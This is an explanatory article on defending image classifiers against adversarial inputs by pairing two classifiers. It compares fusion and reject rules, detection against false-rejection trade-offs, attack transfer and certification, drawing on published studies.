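# Rejecting adversarial inputs when two classifiers disagree: fusion rules, reject decisions and the cost to legitimate users

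## What a two-classifier detector does

A two-classifier detector is a defence for machine-learning systems that sort inputs, most often images, into categories. It is meant to catch adversarial inputs, which are images that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels them. The detector runs two classifiers on the same input and compares their outputs. If the outputs are consistent, the system returns a label. If they aren't, it treats the input as a probable attack and returns no label. The hope is that a change tuned to mislead one classifier won't mislead the other in the same way.

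### Classifiers and adversarial inputs

A modern image classifier is a neural network that takes in pixel values and computes one raw number, a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for frog become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is the class with the largest probability, here cat.

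A classifier can assign a high probability to a wrong label, and attackers can make it do so. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their classifier gave its chosen label an average probability of 92% for legitimate images and 95% for images altered by one common attack, so a check on confidence alone would have done little to tell them apart.

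That attack, the basic iterative method, changes the pixels in many small steps, each in the direction that raises the classifier's error. Anyone with the network's weights can compute this direction, the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels. The reason such tiny changes are enough is less settled. As Metzen, Genewein and colleagues recount in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that an image has so many pixels that many small pushes add up to a large one inside the network. Tanay and Griffin objected that the genuine signal also grows with the number of pixels, and attributed the effect to class boundaries that lie too close to the real images.

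Changing enough pixels can turn any picture into any other, so a claim about attacks needs a limit on the change, called the perturbation budget and written ε. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) defines an altered image x′ as adversarial if its distance from the original x is less than ε and the classifier labels the two differently. The distance can be L-infinity, the largest change to any single pixel value, or L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

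Suppose an image has four grey pixels with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.40, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker changes the first to 0.23 and the third to 0.86. The L-infinity distance is the largest change, 0.04, and the L2 distance is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. If the attacker instead brightens all four pixels by 0.03, the L-infinity distance falls to 0.03 but the L2 distance rises to 0.06. A common L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, allows the evenly brightened image and rules out the one with two altered pixels. An L2 budget of 0.055 does the reverse.

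The 255 comes from image files, which store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Some papers keep that scale. Metzen and colleagues, for example, state L-infinity budgets of 1 to 4 for CIFAR-10, which means 1/255 to 4/255 in the notation above. Budgets under different distances are hard to compare even on the same scale. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests a two-classifier detector at 8/255 for L-infinity and 3.0 for L2. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 values, and changing each by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. If both budgets use the 0-to-1 scale, as the fraction implies, the L2 budget allows much larger changes.

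### One input from start to finish

*Learning to Verify* describes a simple two-classifier detector. The primary classifier picks a label for the image. The second classifier processes the same image, and the probability it gives to that label is the support score. The fusion rule, which turns the two outputs into one number, subtracts the support score from 1, so a higher number means more suspicion. The system rejects the input if this number reaches a threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set one threshold per class, so that 95% of held-out legitimate images with that predicted label stay below it.

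Suppose the threshold is 0.60 for every class. Given an ordinary photograph of a cat, the primary classifier labels it "cat" and the second classifier gives cat a probability of 0.88. The suspicion score is 0.12, so the user gets the answer "cat". An attacker then alters the photograph until the primary classifier labels it "dog". The second classifier still gives cat 0.80 and gives dog 0.15, so the score is 0.85 and the system rejects the image.

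Suppose instead that the alteration only partly fools the second classifier, which now gives cat 0.50 and dog 0.45. The two labels differ, but the score is 0.55, so the system returns the wrong answer, "dog". A fusion rule that rejected every input with differing labels would have stopped the attack. The same two classifiers can therefore catch or miss the same attack depending on how the system combines their outputs.

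After a rejection, a fallback has to handle the input. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a face recognition system could ask a human to verify the person's identity. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to its base.

The detector keeps the primary classifier's label, even if the second classifier is harder to fool, because the primary classifier is more accurate on legitimate inputs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far started their second classifier as a copy of the primary one and trained it further on attacks. On the same set of legitimate CIFAR-10 images, it labelled 85.7% correctly, against 93.4% for the primary classifier. Using the second classifier only as a check requires a second pass through a network for each input, and the system may reject some legitimate inputs.

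### The four outcomes and what researchers measure

An input is either legitimate or adversarial, and the system either accepts or rejects it.

| | System accepts | System rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate input | The user gets the primary classifier's label | False rejection: the user gets no label |
| Adversarial input | Bypass: the attacker's wrong label goes out | Detection: the attacker gets no label |

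Suppose a tester submits 1,000 legitimate images and 200 adversarial ones, all of which fool the primary classifier. The system rejects 40 of the legitimate images, a false rejection rate of 4%, and 150 of the adversarial ones, a detection rate of 75%. It accepts the other 50 adversarial images, so its bypass rate is 25%. Papers usually call the false rejection rate the false positive rate and the detection rate the true positive rate.

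An accepted image can still have the wrong label. The primary classifier mislabels some legitimate images, and the system accepts some of these and rejects others. The false rejection rate counts those rejections as losses, even though accepting those images would only have given the user wrong labels.

Detection figures also depend on whether they include attacks that failed to fool the classifier. Xu and colleagues report successful and failed attacks separately. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their detector rejected 98.15% of the attacks that had fooled the classifier and 20% of those that hadn't. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compute the bypass rate over successful attacks only. Dividing by all attempts would lower the rate whenever the attack was weak, crediting the detector for the attacker's failures.

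A detection rate means very little on its own, since a system that rejects everything detects 100% of attacks. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more legitimate users. Xu and colleagues report figures for one detector at two settings. On MNIST, it caught 98.15% of successful attacks with a false rejection rate of 3.98%. Raising the threshold to reduce false rejections to 0.40% lowered the detection rate to 78.75%. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate fell from 84.53% at 4.93% false rejections to 61.88% at 1.28%.

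The difference matters most where attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are adversarial, the MNIST figures imply that the system stops about 79 attacks and rejects 400 legitimate inputs at the stricter threshold for rejection. At the looser threshold, it stops about 98 attacks and rejects nearly 4,000 legitimate inputs.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false rejection rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means the score separates the two kinds of input perfectly.

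The AUC can make a detector look better than it would be in use, because much of the area comes from thresholds that nobody would deploy. In *Learning to Verify*, the AUC for one L2 attack on photographs of house numbers was 71.5%, which is mediocre but better than chance. At a threshold that rejected 5% of legitimate images, however, the detector caught only 2.4% of adversarial ones, so it rejected legitimate images about twice as often.

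### What the attacker knows, and why transfer matters

All of these rates also depend on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows nothing about the system can submit inputs and observe the outputs, or train a substitute classifier for the same task, attack that, and hope the same inputs fool the real system. An attacker who knows the primary classifier but is unaware of any detector can compute gradients on the primary classifier itself. An attacker who knows both classifiers, the fusion rule and the threshold can mount an adaptive attack by searching for an image that fools the primary classifier and also scores below the threshold.

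NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks of this type as white-box or black-box, depending on whether the attacker can see inside the model. These usual terms don't separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues therefore grade knowledge of the detector separately, as zero, limited or perfect. Limited means that the attacker knows the type of detector but not its architecture or training data.

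*Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2018) reports detection rates above 90% against white-box attacks, but each attack had full access to one of the two classifiers and none to the other. The paper does not include the much harder test of an attacker with access to the whole system.

It is debatable how realistic such an attacker is. Metzen and colleagues point out that a system often has to show its labels to users, while a detector's output normally stays internal. That is a fair point about the detector's score, but a weaker one about its decision to reject, because a system that withholds an answer reveals that it has rejected the input, and an attacker can try again.

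An attacker who doesn't know the second classifier depends on transfer, the tendency of an input made to fool one classifier to fool another as well. An attacker who has only a substitute classifier depends on it entirely. Transfer is common. Metzen and colleagues cite early findings that adversarial images carry over between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on non-overlapping data.

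The defence works against these attackers only when their images fail to transfer to the second classifier. Suppose an attacker makes 100 images that fool the primary classifier, and the second classifier gives the same wrong label to 30 of them. Comparing labels can't detect those 30, because the classifiers agree. The system can catch the other 70, including any that the second classifier mislabels in a different way. But two classifiers that differ enough to stop transfer will also disagree on some ordinary photographs, and each disagreement risks a false rejection.

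An attacker with full knowledge of the system can attack both classifiers at once, rather than relying on an input that fools one to fool the other. More than half of the successful attacks of this type on the detector in *Learning to Verify* stayed within the L-infinity budget.

### Where the idea came from

Checking one network with another goes back to several lines of work around 2017. Metzen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, froze its weights so that its accuracy on legitimate inputs would not fall, and attached a small side branch to one of its inner layers. They trained the branch on genuine images and adversarial versions of them to output the probability that an input was adversarial.

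The branch worked better than one might expect, given that people could not see the alterations. On CIFAR-10, "detectability" exceeded 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Detectability here means the branch's accuracy on a test set that is half genuine and half adversarial, so it averages the detection rate and the share of legitimate inputs accepted. A value of 80% could mean 80% detection with 20% of legitimate inputs rejected, or 62% detection with 2% rejected, and legitimate users would notice that difference in rejections.

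Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the branch and followed a weighted mix of two gradients, one that raised the classifier's error and one that lowered the branch's estimated probability that the input was adversarial. With the right weighting, detectability fell close to the 50% expected by chance, while the classifier still got fewer than 30% of images right. Training the branch against such attacks brought detectability back above 70%. However, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) lists this design among the binary detectors and notes that attackers can bypass many detection schemes.

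A second approach, which Xu and colleagues call prediction inconsistency, developed alongside the first. It needs no branch trained to recognise attacks. The system makes several predictions for one input and treats disagreement among them as a warning, because one adversarial input may not fool every model. Feinman and colleagues obtained these predictions by randomly switching off parts of a single network. Xu and colleagues ran one network on the original image and on simplified copies of it, with fewer colours or some blurring. Bagnall and colleagues trained an ensemble of separate models, work that *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes as "prediction mismatch".

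Monteiro and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2018 by feeding the probabilities from two independently trained classifiers into a further model, which learned to tell genuine inputs from attacks. They objected that the methods of Feinman and of Xu both reuse a single network, so an attack computed on its gradients affects all the predictions in similar ways. Their method instead called for two classifiers with matching accuracy and substantially different structures. On CIFAR-10 they used VGG16 and ResNet50, which reached 92.5% and 92.0% accuracy.

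## How the two classifiers are made to differ

The two classifiers should agree on legitimate inputs but make different errors on adversarial ones. It is easy to meet only one of these requirements. An exact copy of the primary classifier agrees with it on every legitimate image, but also on every adversarial one, so comparing the two detects no adversarial images. A second classifier that picks one of ten labels at random disagrees with the primary one on about 90% of adversarial images, but rejecting inputs on disagreement would also reject about 90% of legitimate images.

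Making the two classifiers disagree on adversarial images conflicts with keeping them in agreement on legitimate ones, because an adversarial image is so close to the legitimate image it was made from. If training makes the second classifier respond differently to slightly altered images, it will probably respond differently to some ordinary ones too, especially blurred or unusual photographs. But a second classifier trained to match the primary one closely is likely to share its weaknesses.

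A gap in accuracy also guarantees some disagreement. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a second classifier that is 7.7 percentage points less accurate than the primary one on legitimate CIFAR-10 images, so rejecting every disagreement would reject at least 7.7% of those images. Their system rejected about 5.6%, which was possible only because it accepts some images that the two classifiers label differently.

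### Different architectures

The most obvious way to make two classifiers differ is to give them different architectures, meaning different arrangements of layers and connections. An attack follows the gradient of one network, so its pixel changes should have less effect on a second network that computes its output differently. Monteiro and colleagues relied on this in 2018 when they paired VGG16 with ResNet50.

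More recent measurements of transfer are discouraging. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tested nine attacks across 181 classifiers. It computed each attack on a substitute classifier, or surrogate, and measured how often other classifiers mislabelled the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, attacks computed on standard classifiers raised the average error rate of twelve other standard classifiers from 6.0% to 77.4%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the average error rate rose from 24.2% to 57.4% with a budget of 4/255.

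These figures can overstate how many attacks a detector that compares labels would miss, because they count all wrong labels, and the detector misses an attack only when both classifiers give the same wrong label. Still, if an attack on one standard network makes others misclassify three images in four, a difference in architecture is a weak basis for a defence.

Some architectures also differ less than their names suggest. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found strong transfer from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201, a larger network of the same design, and from EfficientNet to MobileNetV3, which they note borrows elements of EfficientNet. Measuring transfer between two candidate networks is safer than guessing it from their names.

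*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) compares a more varied set of eight models, including a support vector machine, which is not a neural network. No model was fully immune to attacks generated on the others, although one pair had a transfer rate of only 0.6%. The paper computes this rate as 1 minus a model's accuracy on the attacked images, so it includes any images the model would have mislabelled anyway.

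In the 2026 conference paper *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, Shen, Bi and colleagues tested a detector called MIAED. It pairs the primary classifier, in this case ResNet50, with a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, and rejects an input when their labels differ. On CIFAR-10, it caught between 69% and 82% of adversarial images, depending on the attack, and rejected 7.8% of legitimate ones. On ImageNet, it caught 66% to 73% and rejected 10.6%. Shen and colleagues attribute the weaker ImageNet results to the larger number of classes, which makes it harder for the second network to match the primary one. The attacks in this test were not designed to evade the detector.

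### A standard classifier beside a robust one

Two classifiers can also differ in how well they withstand attacks. The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce its average error L on images x with correct labels y. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst altered version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

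Here f is the classifier with weights θ, δ is the change to the pixels, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is an attack, which training approximates by gradient steps within the budget ε. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked image correctly. Training alternates between the two.

Awad and colleagues suggest why an attack that fools a standard classifier might not fool a robust one. They mapped the pixels that most influenced two versions of DenseNet121 as each classified a photograph of an ostrich. The standard version relied heavily on feather texture and patches of background, and the adversarially trained version on the head, body and legs. Small pixel changes can disrupt a texture while leaving larger shapes intact.

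Fenaux and colleagues measured transfer in both directions, taking their robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of models with various defences. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the error rate on average. For attacks made on a robust classifier, the figures are for the second most robust of the three surrogates they tried.

| Attack made on | Standard, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Standard, ImageNet | Robust, ImageNet |
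|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | +71.4 | +2.5 | +33.2 | +1.7 |
| Robust classifier | +20.9 | +9.0 | +8.2 | +4.2 |

Attacks made on standard classifiers barely affected robust ones, which is what a detector that pairs the two needs. An attacker who suspects that the second classifier is robust can do better by using a robust surrogate, although the attack then fools standard classifiers less often. With the VNI-FGSM attack on CIFAR-10, this change raised the error rate of robust classifiers from 15.7% to 29.5% and cut that of standard classifiers from 85.6% to 29.8%. If the system rejects every disagreement, an attack has to fool both classifiers, so on average it can succeed on at most 15.7% of images with the standard surrogate and 29.5% with the robust one. Part of each figure is ordinary error, because robust classifiers mislabel 12.3% of images without any attack.

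Awad and colleagues found that attacks made on robust networks transferred better than attacks made on standard ones, to both robust and standard targets. On ImageNet, attacks made on standard networks left robust networks with 48.1% accuracy and other standard networks with 32.9%. Attacks made on robust networks reduced these figures to 13.2% and 26.6%. Fenaux and colleagues found the opposite for standard targets. Differences between the studies could explain this. Awad and colleagues used a single attack with a budget of 16/255, four times that of Fenaux and colleagues, and trained their robust networks against changes of only 2/255. At the larger budget, at least, two robust networks would make a poor pair because attacks on one often fool the other.

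The main drawback of a robust second classifier is its lower accuracy. The robust classifiers that Fenaux and colleagues tested averaged 87.7% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, against 94.0% for the standard ones. A pair with these accuracies must disagree on at least 6.3% of legitimate inputs.

*Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier detector built from two ResNet-18 networks. Its robust classifier was trained on images whose pixel values had been shuffled with a secret key, instead of by adversarial training. The method cuts an image into square blocks, rearranges the values inside every block in the same key-dependent order, and puts the blocks back together. An attacker without the key can't compute how changing a given pixel will affect this network.

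On CIFAR-10, an iterative attack called PGD, with a budget of 8/255, reduced the plain network's accuracy from 95.2% to 10.0%. The robust network's accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.2%. Osakabe and colleagues trained a detector on the logits of both networks, using 8,000 legitimate and 8,000 attacked images, and tested it on 2,000 of each. Its AUC was 100% for PGD and 95.2% for two other attacks, but 80.5% for FGSM, which changes the image in a single step.

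They attribute the poor result to FGSM being a weak attack. The plain network still labelled 55.7% of the FGSM images correctly, so on many of them it gave no wrong label that could differ from the robust network's. A detector trained only on images from another attack, CW, was 55.3% accurate on FGSM, close to the 50% expected by chance, but 96.1% accurate on PGD.

The paper gives no detection rate or false rejection rate, but its accuracy figures set limits on them. An accuracy of 99.9% on the PGD test means about 4 errors in 4,000 images, so the detector wrongly rejected at most 0.2% of the 2,000 legitimate ones. On the CW test, accuracy was 93.9%, so the false rejection rate could be as high as 12.2%. The attacks in these tests did not target the detector.

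Vashagh and Razavi-Far adapted adversarial training to the pair of classifiers. The training attacks generate images designed to push the primary classifier towards a chosen wrong label while raising the second classifier's error. A further term makes the primary network's internal activity resemble its response to genuine images of that class.

The second classifier then learns from a loss with three parts. The first penalises wrong labels on legitimate images, and the second, with a weight of 1.5, penalises wrong labels on attacked ones. The third, called distillation, has a weight of 0.5 and penalises differences between the two classifiers' probabilities on legitimate images. The loss therefore covers both demands on the pair, but the gap in accuracy remains. Tests that removed parts of the method showed that training on the attacks accounted for most of the improvement in detection,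 while imitating the internal activity of genuine images mainly helped accuracy on legitimate inputs.

### A second classifier with another objective

Two networks may also develop different weaknesses if they learn different tasks. Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) tried this on MNIST in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*. Their primary classifier was LeNet, a small network trained to output labels. They paired it with a triplet network, which learns how similar images are.

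A triplet network converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. It trains on three images at a time: an anchor x, an image x₊ of the same class and an image x₋ of a different class. The loss is

max(0, α + d(x, x₊) − d(x, x₋))

where d is the distance between two embeddings and α is a chosen margin. Suppose the margin is 0.2, the same-class image lies at a distance of 0.5 and the other image at 0.6. The loss is 0.1, and training pushes the embeddings until the gap between the distances is at least 0.2.

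The system compares a new image's embedding with those of 50 random training images of each digit, averages the similarities for each digit, and converts the averages into probabilities with a softmax. The detector rejects the image if the two networks' probabilities for the digit LeNet predicts differ by 0.4 or more. An attack that fools LeNet should usually fail to make the triplet network predict the same wrong digit, since it would also have to move the image's embedding close to that digit's embeddings.

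The results partly support this. Of the images that Adam and colleagues altered with FGSM to attack LeNet, 1,060 fooled the triplet network, but the detector missed only 70 of them. However, the detector also rejected many legitimate images. The networks agreed on 91.1% of legitimate images, and Adam and colleagues conclude that false positives are "not a major concern". They don't state a false rejection rate, but they report that the detector was 90% to 91% accurate on unaltered images, which implies that it rejected nearly one in ten. That is a lot for handwritten digits, which LeNet alone classified with 99% accuracy.

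In a test on LeNet with added noise-removing components, the CW attack targeted the classifier and the detector together. It fooled the classifier on 70.3% of images in one version of the defence, and the detector's accuracy was 63.5%. The paper subtracts figures like these and concludes that fewer than 7% of attacks fooled both, but the difference is only the smallest share that could have done so. If the detector missed 36.5% of attacked images, anywhere from 6.8% to 36.5% could have fooled both.

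### Training for disagreement

Differences in architecture or objective only make it more likely that the two classifiers will make different errors. Adam and colleagues also tried to reduce the transfer of attacks directly by changing the angle between two networks' gradients. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two networks' scores for the same wrong label. A small change δ to the pixels alters the second network's score by about g₂·δ, the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products. An attacker who knows only the first network moves along g₁, which changes the second network's score roughly in proportion to g₁·g₂. If the gradients are at right angles, that product is zero and the attack has almost no effect on the second network.

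In one experiment, eight pairs of LeNet networks were trained to have gradients at right angles to each other, and eight pairs to have parallel gradients. On MNIST, the median transfer rate was about 17% for the right-angle pairs and 92% for the parallel pairs. This is strong evidence that gradient direction matters for transfer, at least in small networks on an easy task.

Adam and colleagues propose a detector whose two networks have matching predictions and perpendicular gradients. They expect that it would be difficult to fool both networks in the same way, but acknowledge that it is unclear how to balance perpendicular gradients against accuracy. Perpendicular gradients offer much less protection against an attacker who knows both networks. That attacker can move the input along g₁ + g₂, the sum of the gradients of the two networks' scores for the wrong label, which raises both scores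 even when the gradients are perpendicular.

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, encouraged disagreement through the networks' outputs instead. They trained five networks together, though the same loss works for two:

J = J_e + λJ_a

J_e is the classification error on unaltered images, averaged over the networks, so minimising it keeps their predictions accurate. J_a is the average agreement between pairs of networks on copies of the images with random noise added, and minimising it makes their outputs differ on those copies. λ sets the weight of disagreement relative to accuracy.

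The method measures agreement by multiplying the probabilities that two networks give to each class and adding up the products. If both give cat 0.9 and dog 0.1, their agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If one of them gives cat 0.1 and dog 0.9 instead, their agreement falls to 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The agreement penalty, J_a, does not depend on the correct label, so it penalises two networks for agreeing even when both are right about a slightly noisy photograph. Training involves no attacks. Bagnall and colleagues hoped that networks that disagree on random noise would also disagree on adversarial changes.

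On unaltered images, the false rejection rate was 0.9% for MNIST and 4.6% for CIFAR-10. Harmless random noise raised it to 30.4% and 39.2%. Cameras and file compression also disturb pixel values, so a deployed system may wrongly reject more images than the lower figures suggest.

Detection depended heavily on the attack. These are the rates for attackers who had the weights of all five networks but aimed only to raise J_e:

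| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.7% | 48.8% |
| CW | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| DeepFool | 45.0% | 42.6% |

DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, so the networks may disagree little on the images it produces. When Bagnall and colleagues used the basic iterative method to increase both the networks' error and their agreement, detection on CIFAR-10 fell to 27.1% and only 26.4% of the attacked images got the correct label.

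A CW attack that was not tailored to the ensemble was even harder to detect. On CIFAR-10, the system rejected 6.4% of these images and mislabelled half of the rest. Some of those errors would have happened anyway, since the ensemble mislabels 18.4% of unaltered images, but training networks to disagree on random noise did not make them disagree on every kind of attack.

### Running costs and access to training data

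Running both networks can take very little time on modern hardware. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image and 1.4 milliseconds per larger STL-10 image. For MIAED, Shen and colleagues measured about 0.15 seconds per image with a local primary classifier and 1.5 seconds with a commercial Baidu service, where communication takes most of the time. A method that compares labels across about 1,000 noisy copies of an image took 700 seconds with the same service.

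*KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) avoids a second network by comparing an image's embedding with the average embedding of each class in two ways, each of which produces a label. One measure, the KL divergence, is sensitive to small changes spread across many of the embedding's numbers. The other counts the numbers that differ by more than a threshold, so it responds to large changes in a few of them. The system rejects the image if the two labels differ.

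Li and Shoukry prove that a sufficiently small change to the embedding can't mislead both measures, provided that the classes are far enough apart and both measures label the unaltered image correctly. They fine-tune the network on unaltered images to make the two measures more likely to agree on them. On CIFAR-10, the method detected 97% of adversarial images, and 96% of the images it rejected were adversarial. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, the figures were 94% and 71%. If the tests used equal numbers of legitimate and adversarial images, the method wrongly rejected about 4% of legitimate images on CIFAR-10 and 38% on Tiny-ImageNet.

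Training data can be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Many organisations rent a classifier from a company such as Amazon or Google and receive only labels and confidence scores for the images they send. They can't inspect the model or its training images, and they may not know every label it can return. Shen and colleagues simulated this by giving the detector training images from only 10 of the primary classifier's 1,000 ImageNet classes. They left MIAED out of that comparison because it fails completely on images from classes it has not learned. When the primary classifier correctly labels a legitimate image from one of the other 990 classes, the second classifier can't return the same label, so the system rejects the image.

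## Rejecting whenever the two labels differ

The simplest fusion rule uses only the labels. If the two classifiers give the same label, the system returns it. If they give different labels, the system rejects the input. With y₁ for the primary classifier's label and y₂ for the second classifier's, the verdict on an input x is

D(x) = 0 (accept) if y₁ = y₂, and 1 (reject) if y₁ ≠ y₂

*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) states this rule for two labels that come from different features inside one network. The rule works the same way for two separate classifiers.

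An attack gets past this rule only if both classifiers give the same wrong label.

The rule has no threshold, so it needs no calibration or examples of attacks. But the only way to change its detection rate or false rejection rate is to replace or retrain a classifier. The rule can also reject an image when the two classifiers' outputs are almost identical. If one gives cat 0.51 and dog 0.49, and the other gives cat 0.49 and dog 0.51, their labels differ and the system rejects the image. A graded score, which compares the probabilities, could accept it.

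### Unanimity, majority and averaging

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) compares three ways to combine n classifiers, including unanimity and majority voting. Under unanimity, the system returns a label only if all n classifiers give it. Under majority voting, more than half must give it. With two classifiers, more than half means both, so these two rules are the same.

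Under averaging, the system averages the classifiers' output vectors and returns the class with the largest average. Some class always has the largest average, so the system never rejects an input. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat. The primary classifier's logits are 6 for dog and 2 for cat, and the second classifier's are 1 for dog and 4 for cat. The averages are 3.5 for dog and 3.0 for cat, so the system returns "dog" and the attack succeeds. A unanimity rule would have rejected the photograph because the two classifiers chose different labels.

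If the second classifier's logit for cat had been 6 instead of 4, the average for cat would have been 4.0 and the user would have received the right answer, while requiring unanimity would have produced no answer. But averaging lets the more confident classifier determine the label, which is risky when attacks can make a classifier very confident in a wrong label.

When the classifiers agree, averaging returns their shared label, because a class with the largest value in every vector also has the largest sum. Averaging and unanimity therefore differ only when the classifiers disagree.

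When a system answers only if all its classifiers agree, adding a classifier can turn an answer into a rejection but not the reverse, so larger groups give fewer wrong answers and reject more users. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) describes an early detector that treats an input as adversarial unless all its predictors agree. The test used attacks computed on a separate network, so it measured only how well the detector handles transferred attacks.

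### What the rule costs on legitimate inputs

The two classifiers' error rates bound the share of legitimate inputs that the rule rejects. Let e₁ be the share of legitimate inputs that the primary classifier mislabels, and e₂ the share that the second classifier mislabels. Let b be the share that both mislabel, and s the share to which both give the same wrong label. Then s is at most b, and b is at most the smaller of e₁ and e₂.

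Some rejections cost the user a right answer. They happen when the primary classifier is right and the second classifier is wrong, which is a share e₂ − b of legitimate inputs. Other rejections prevent an error. They happen when the primary classifier is wrong and the second classifier doesn't repeat its wrong label, a share e₁ − s. Adding the two gives

disagreement rate = (e₂ − b) + (e₁ − s) = e₁ + e₂ − b − s

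The rejection rate for legitimate inputs is highest, at e₁ + e₂, when the classifiers never err on the same input, since b and s are then zero. It is lowest, at |e₁ − e₂|, when the less accurate classifier repeats every error the other makes, since b and s then both equal the smaller error rate. A share s of legitimate inputs still gets a wrong answer, because both classifiers give the same wrong label.

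Vashagh and Razavi-Far's primary and second classifiers have error rates of 6.57% and 14.30% on CIFAR-10. If an operator compared the classifiers' labels instead of using the support score, the labels would differ on between 7.73% and 20.87% of images. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 legitimate images at both limits and at an invented point between them.

| How the errors overlap | Rejected | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Wrong answers returned |
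|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second classifier repeats every error of the primary one | 773 | 773 | 0 | 657 |
| Both err on 400 images and give the same wrong label on 300 | 1,387 | 1,030 | 357 | 300 |
| They never err on the same image | 2,087 | 1,430 | 657 | 0 |

The top row has the lowest rejection rate but the worst result for users, because 773 people lose a right answer and the system avoids no errors. A low disagreement rate on legitimate inputs is therefore not enough to show that a pair works well, since the second classifier may just be repeating the primary one's mistakes.

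With these error rates, rejecting whenever the two labels differ always loses more right answers than it avoids errors. The second classifier mislabels 773 more images than the primary one, so the rule rejects at least 773 images that the primary one labels correctly. The loss would be exactly 773 if the second classifier also erred on all 657 images that the primary one mislabels. Even if it gave a different wrong label every time, the rule would avoid only 657 errors.

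Two equally accurate classifiers do better. If both have error rate e, the rule loses e − b right answers and avoids e − s errors. Because s can't exceed b, the rule avoids at least as many errors as it loses right answers. This supports Monteiro and colleagues' requirement that the two classifiers match in accuracy, although their method fed the outputs to a further model instead of comparing labels. The table applies the formula to their classifier pairs and to those of Vashagh and Razavi-Far.

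| Pair | Primary error | Second error | Lowest disagreement | Highest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, CIFAR-10 | 6.57% | 14.30% | 7.73% | 20.87% |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, house numbers | 3.87% | 6.83% | 2.96% | 10.70% |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, STL-10 | 26.63% | 31.70% | 5.07% | 58.33% |
| Monteiro and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7.50% | 7.96% | 0.46% | 15.46% |
| Monteiro and colleagues, MNIST | 2.43% | 3.38% | 0.95% | 5.81% |

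These ranges are wide, and a low minimum doesn't mean that the actual disagreement rate is low. Monteiro and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 classifiers could disagree on anywhere from one legitimate image in 200 to nearly one in six. The actual rate probably lies well inside that range, because some photographs are hard for most classifiers and the errors overlap. An operator can measure it by running both classifiers on ordinary inputs and counting disagreements, but needs the correct labels to separate correct answers lost from errors avoided. Whether rejecting these inputs is worthwhile then depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

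### Proving that no attack can succeed

An experiment with attacks can show only that those attacks failed. Certification proves that no change to a given image within a given perturbation budget can fool the system, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. Wong and Kolter (2017) argue in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* that any weaker defence risks depending on secrecy.

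Nobody can check every altered version of an image, so certification methods calculate limits on what the network could output. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, describe a simple method, interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take within the budget and calculates the range of every number in the network, layer by layer, up to the logits.

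Suppose a number in the next layer equals twice one pixel minus another. If the attack budget keeps the first pixel between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, the result lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible logit for the correct label is above the highest possible logit for every other label, no attack within the budget can change the predicted label.

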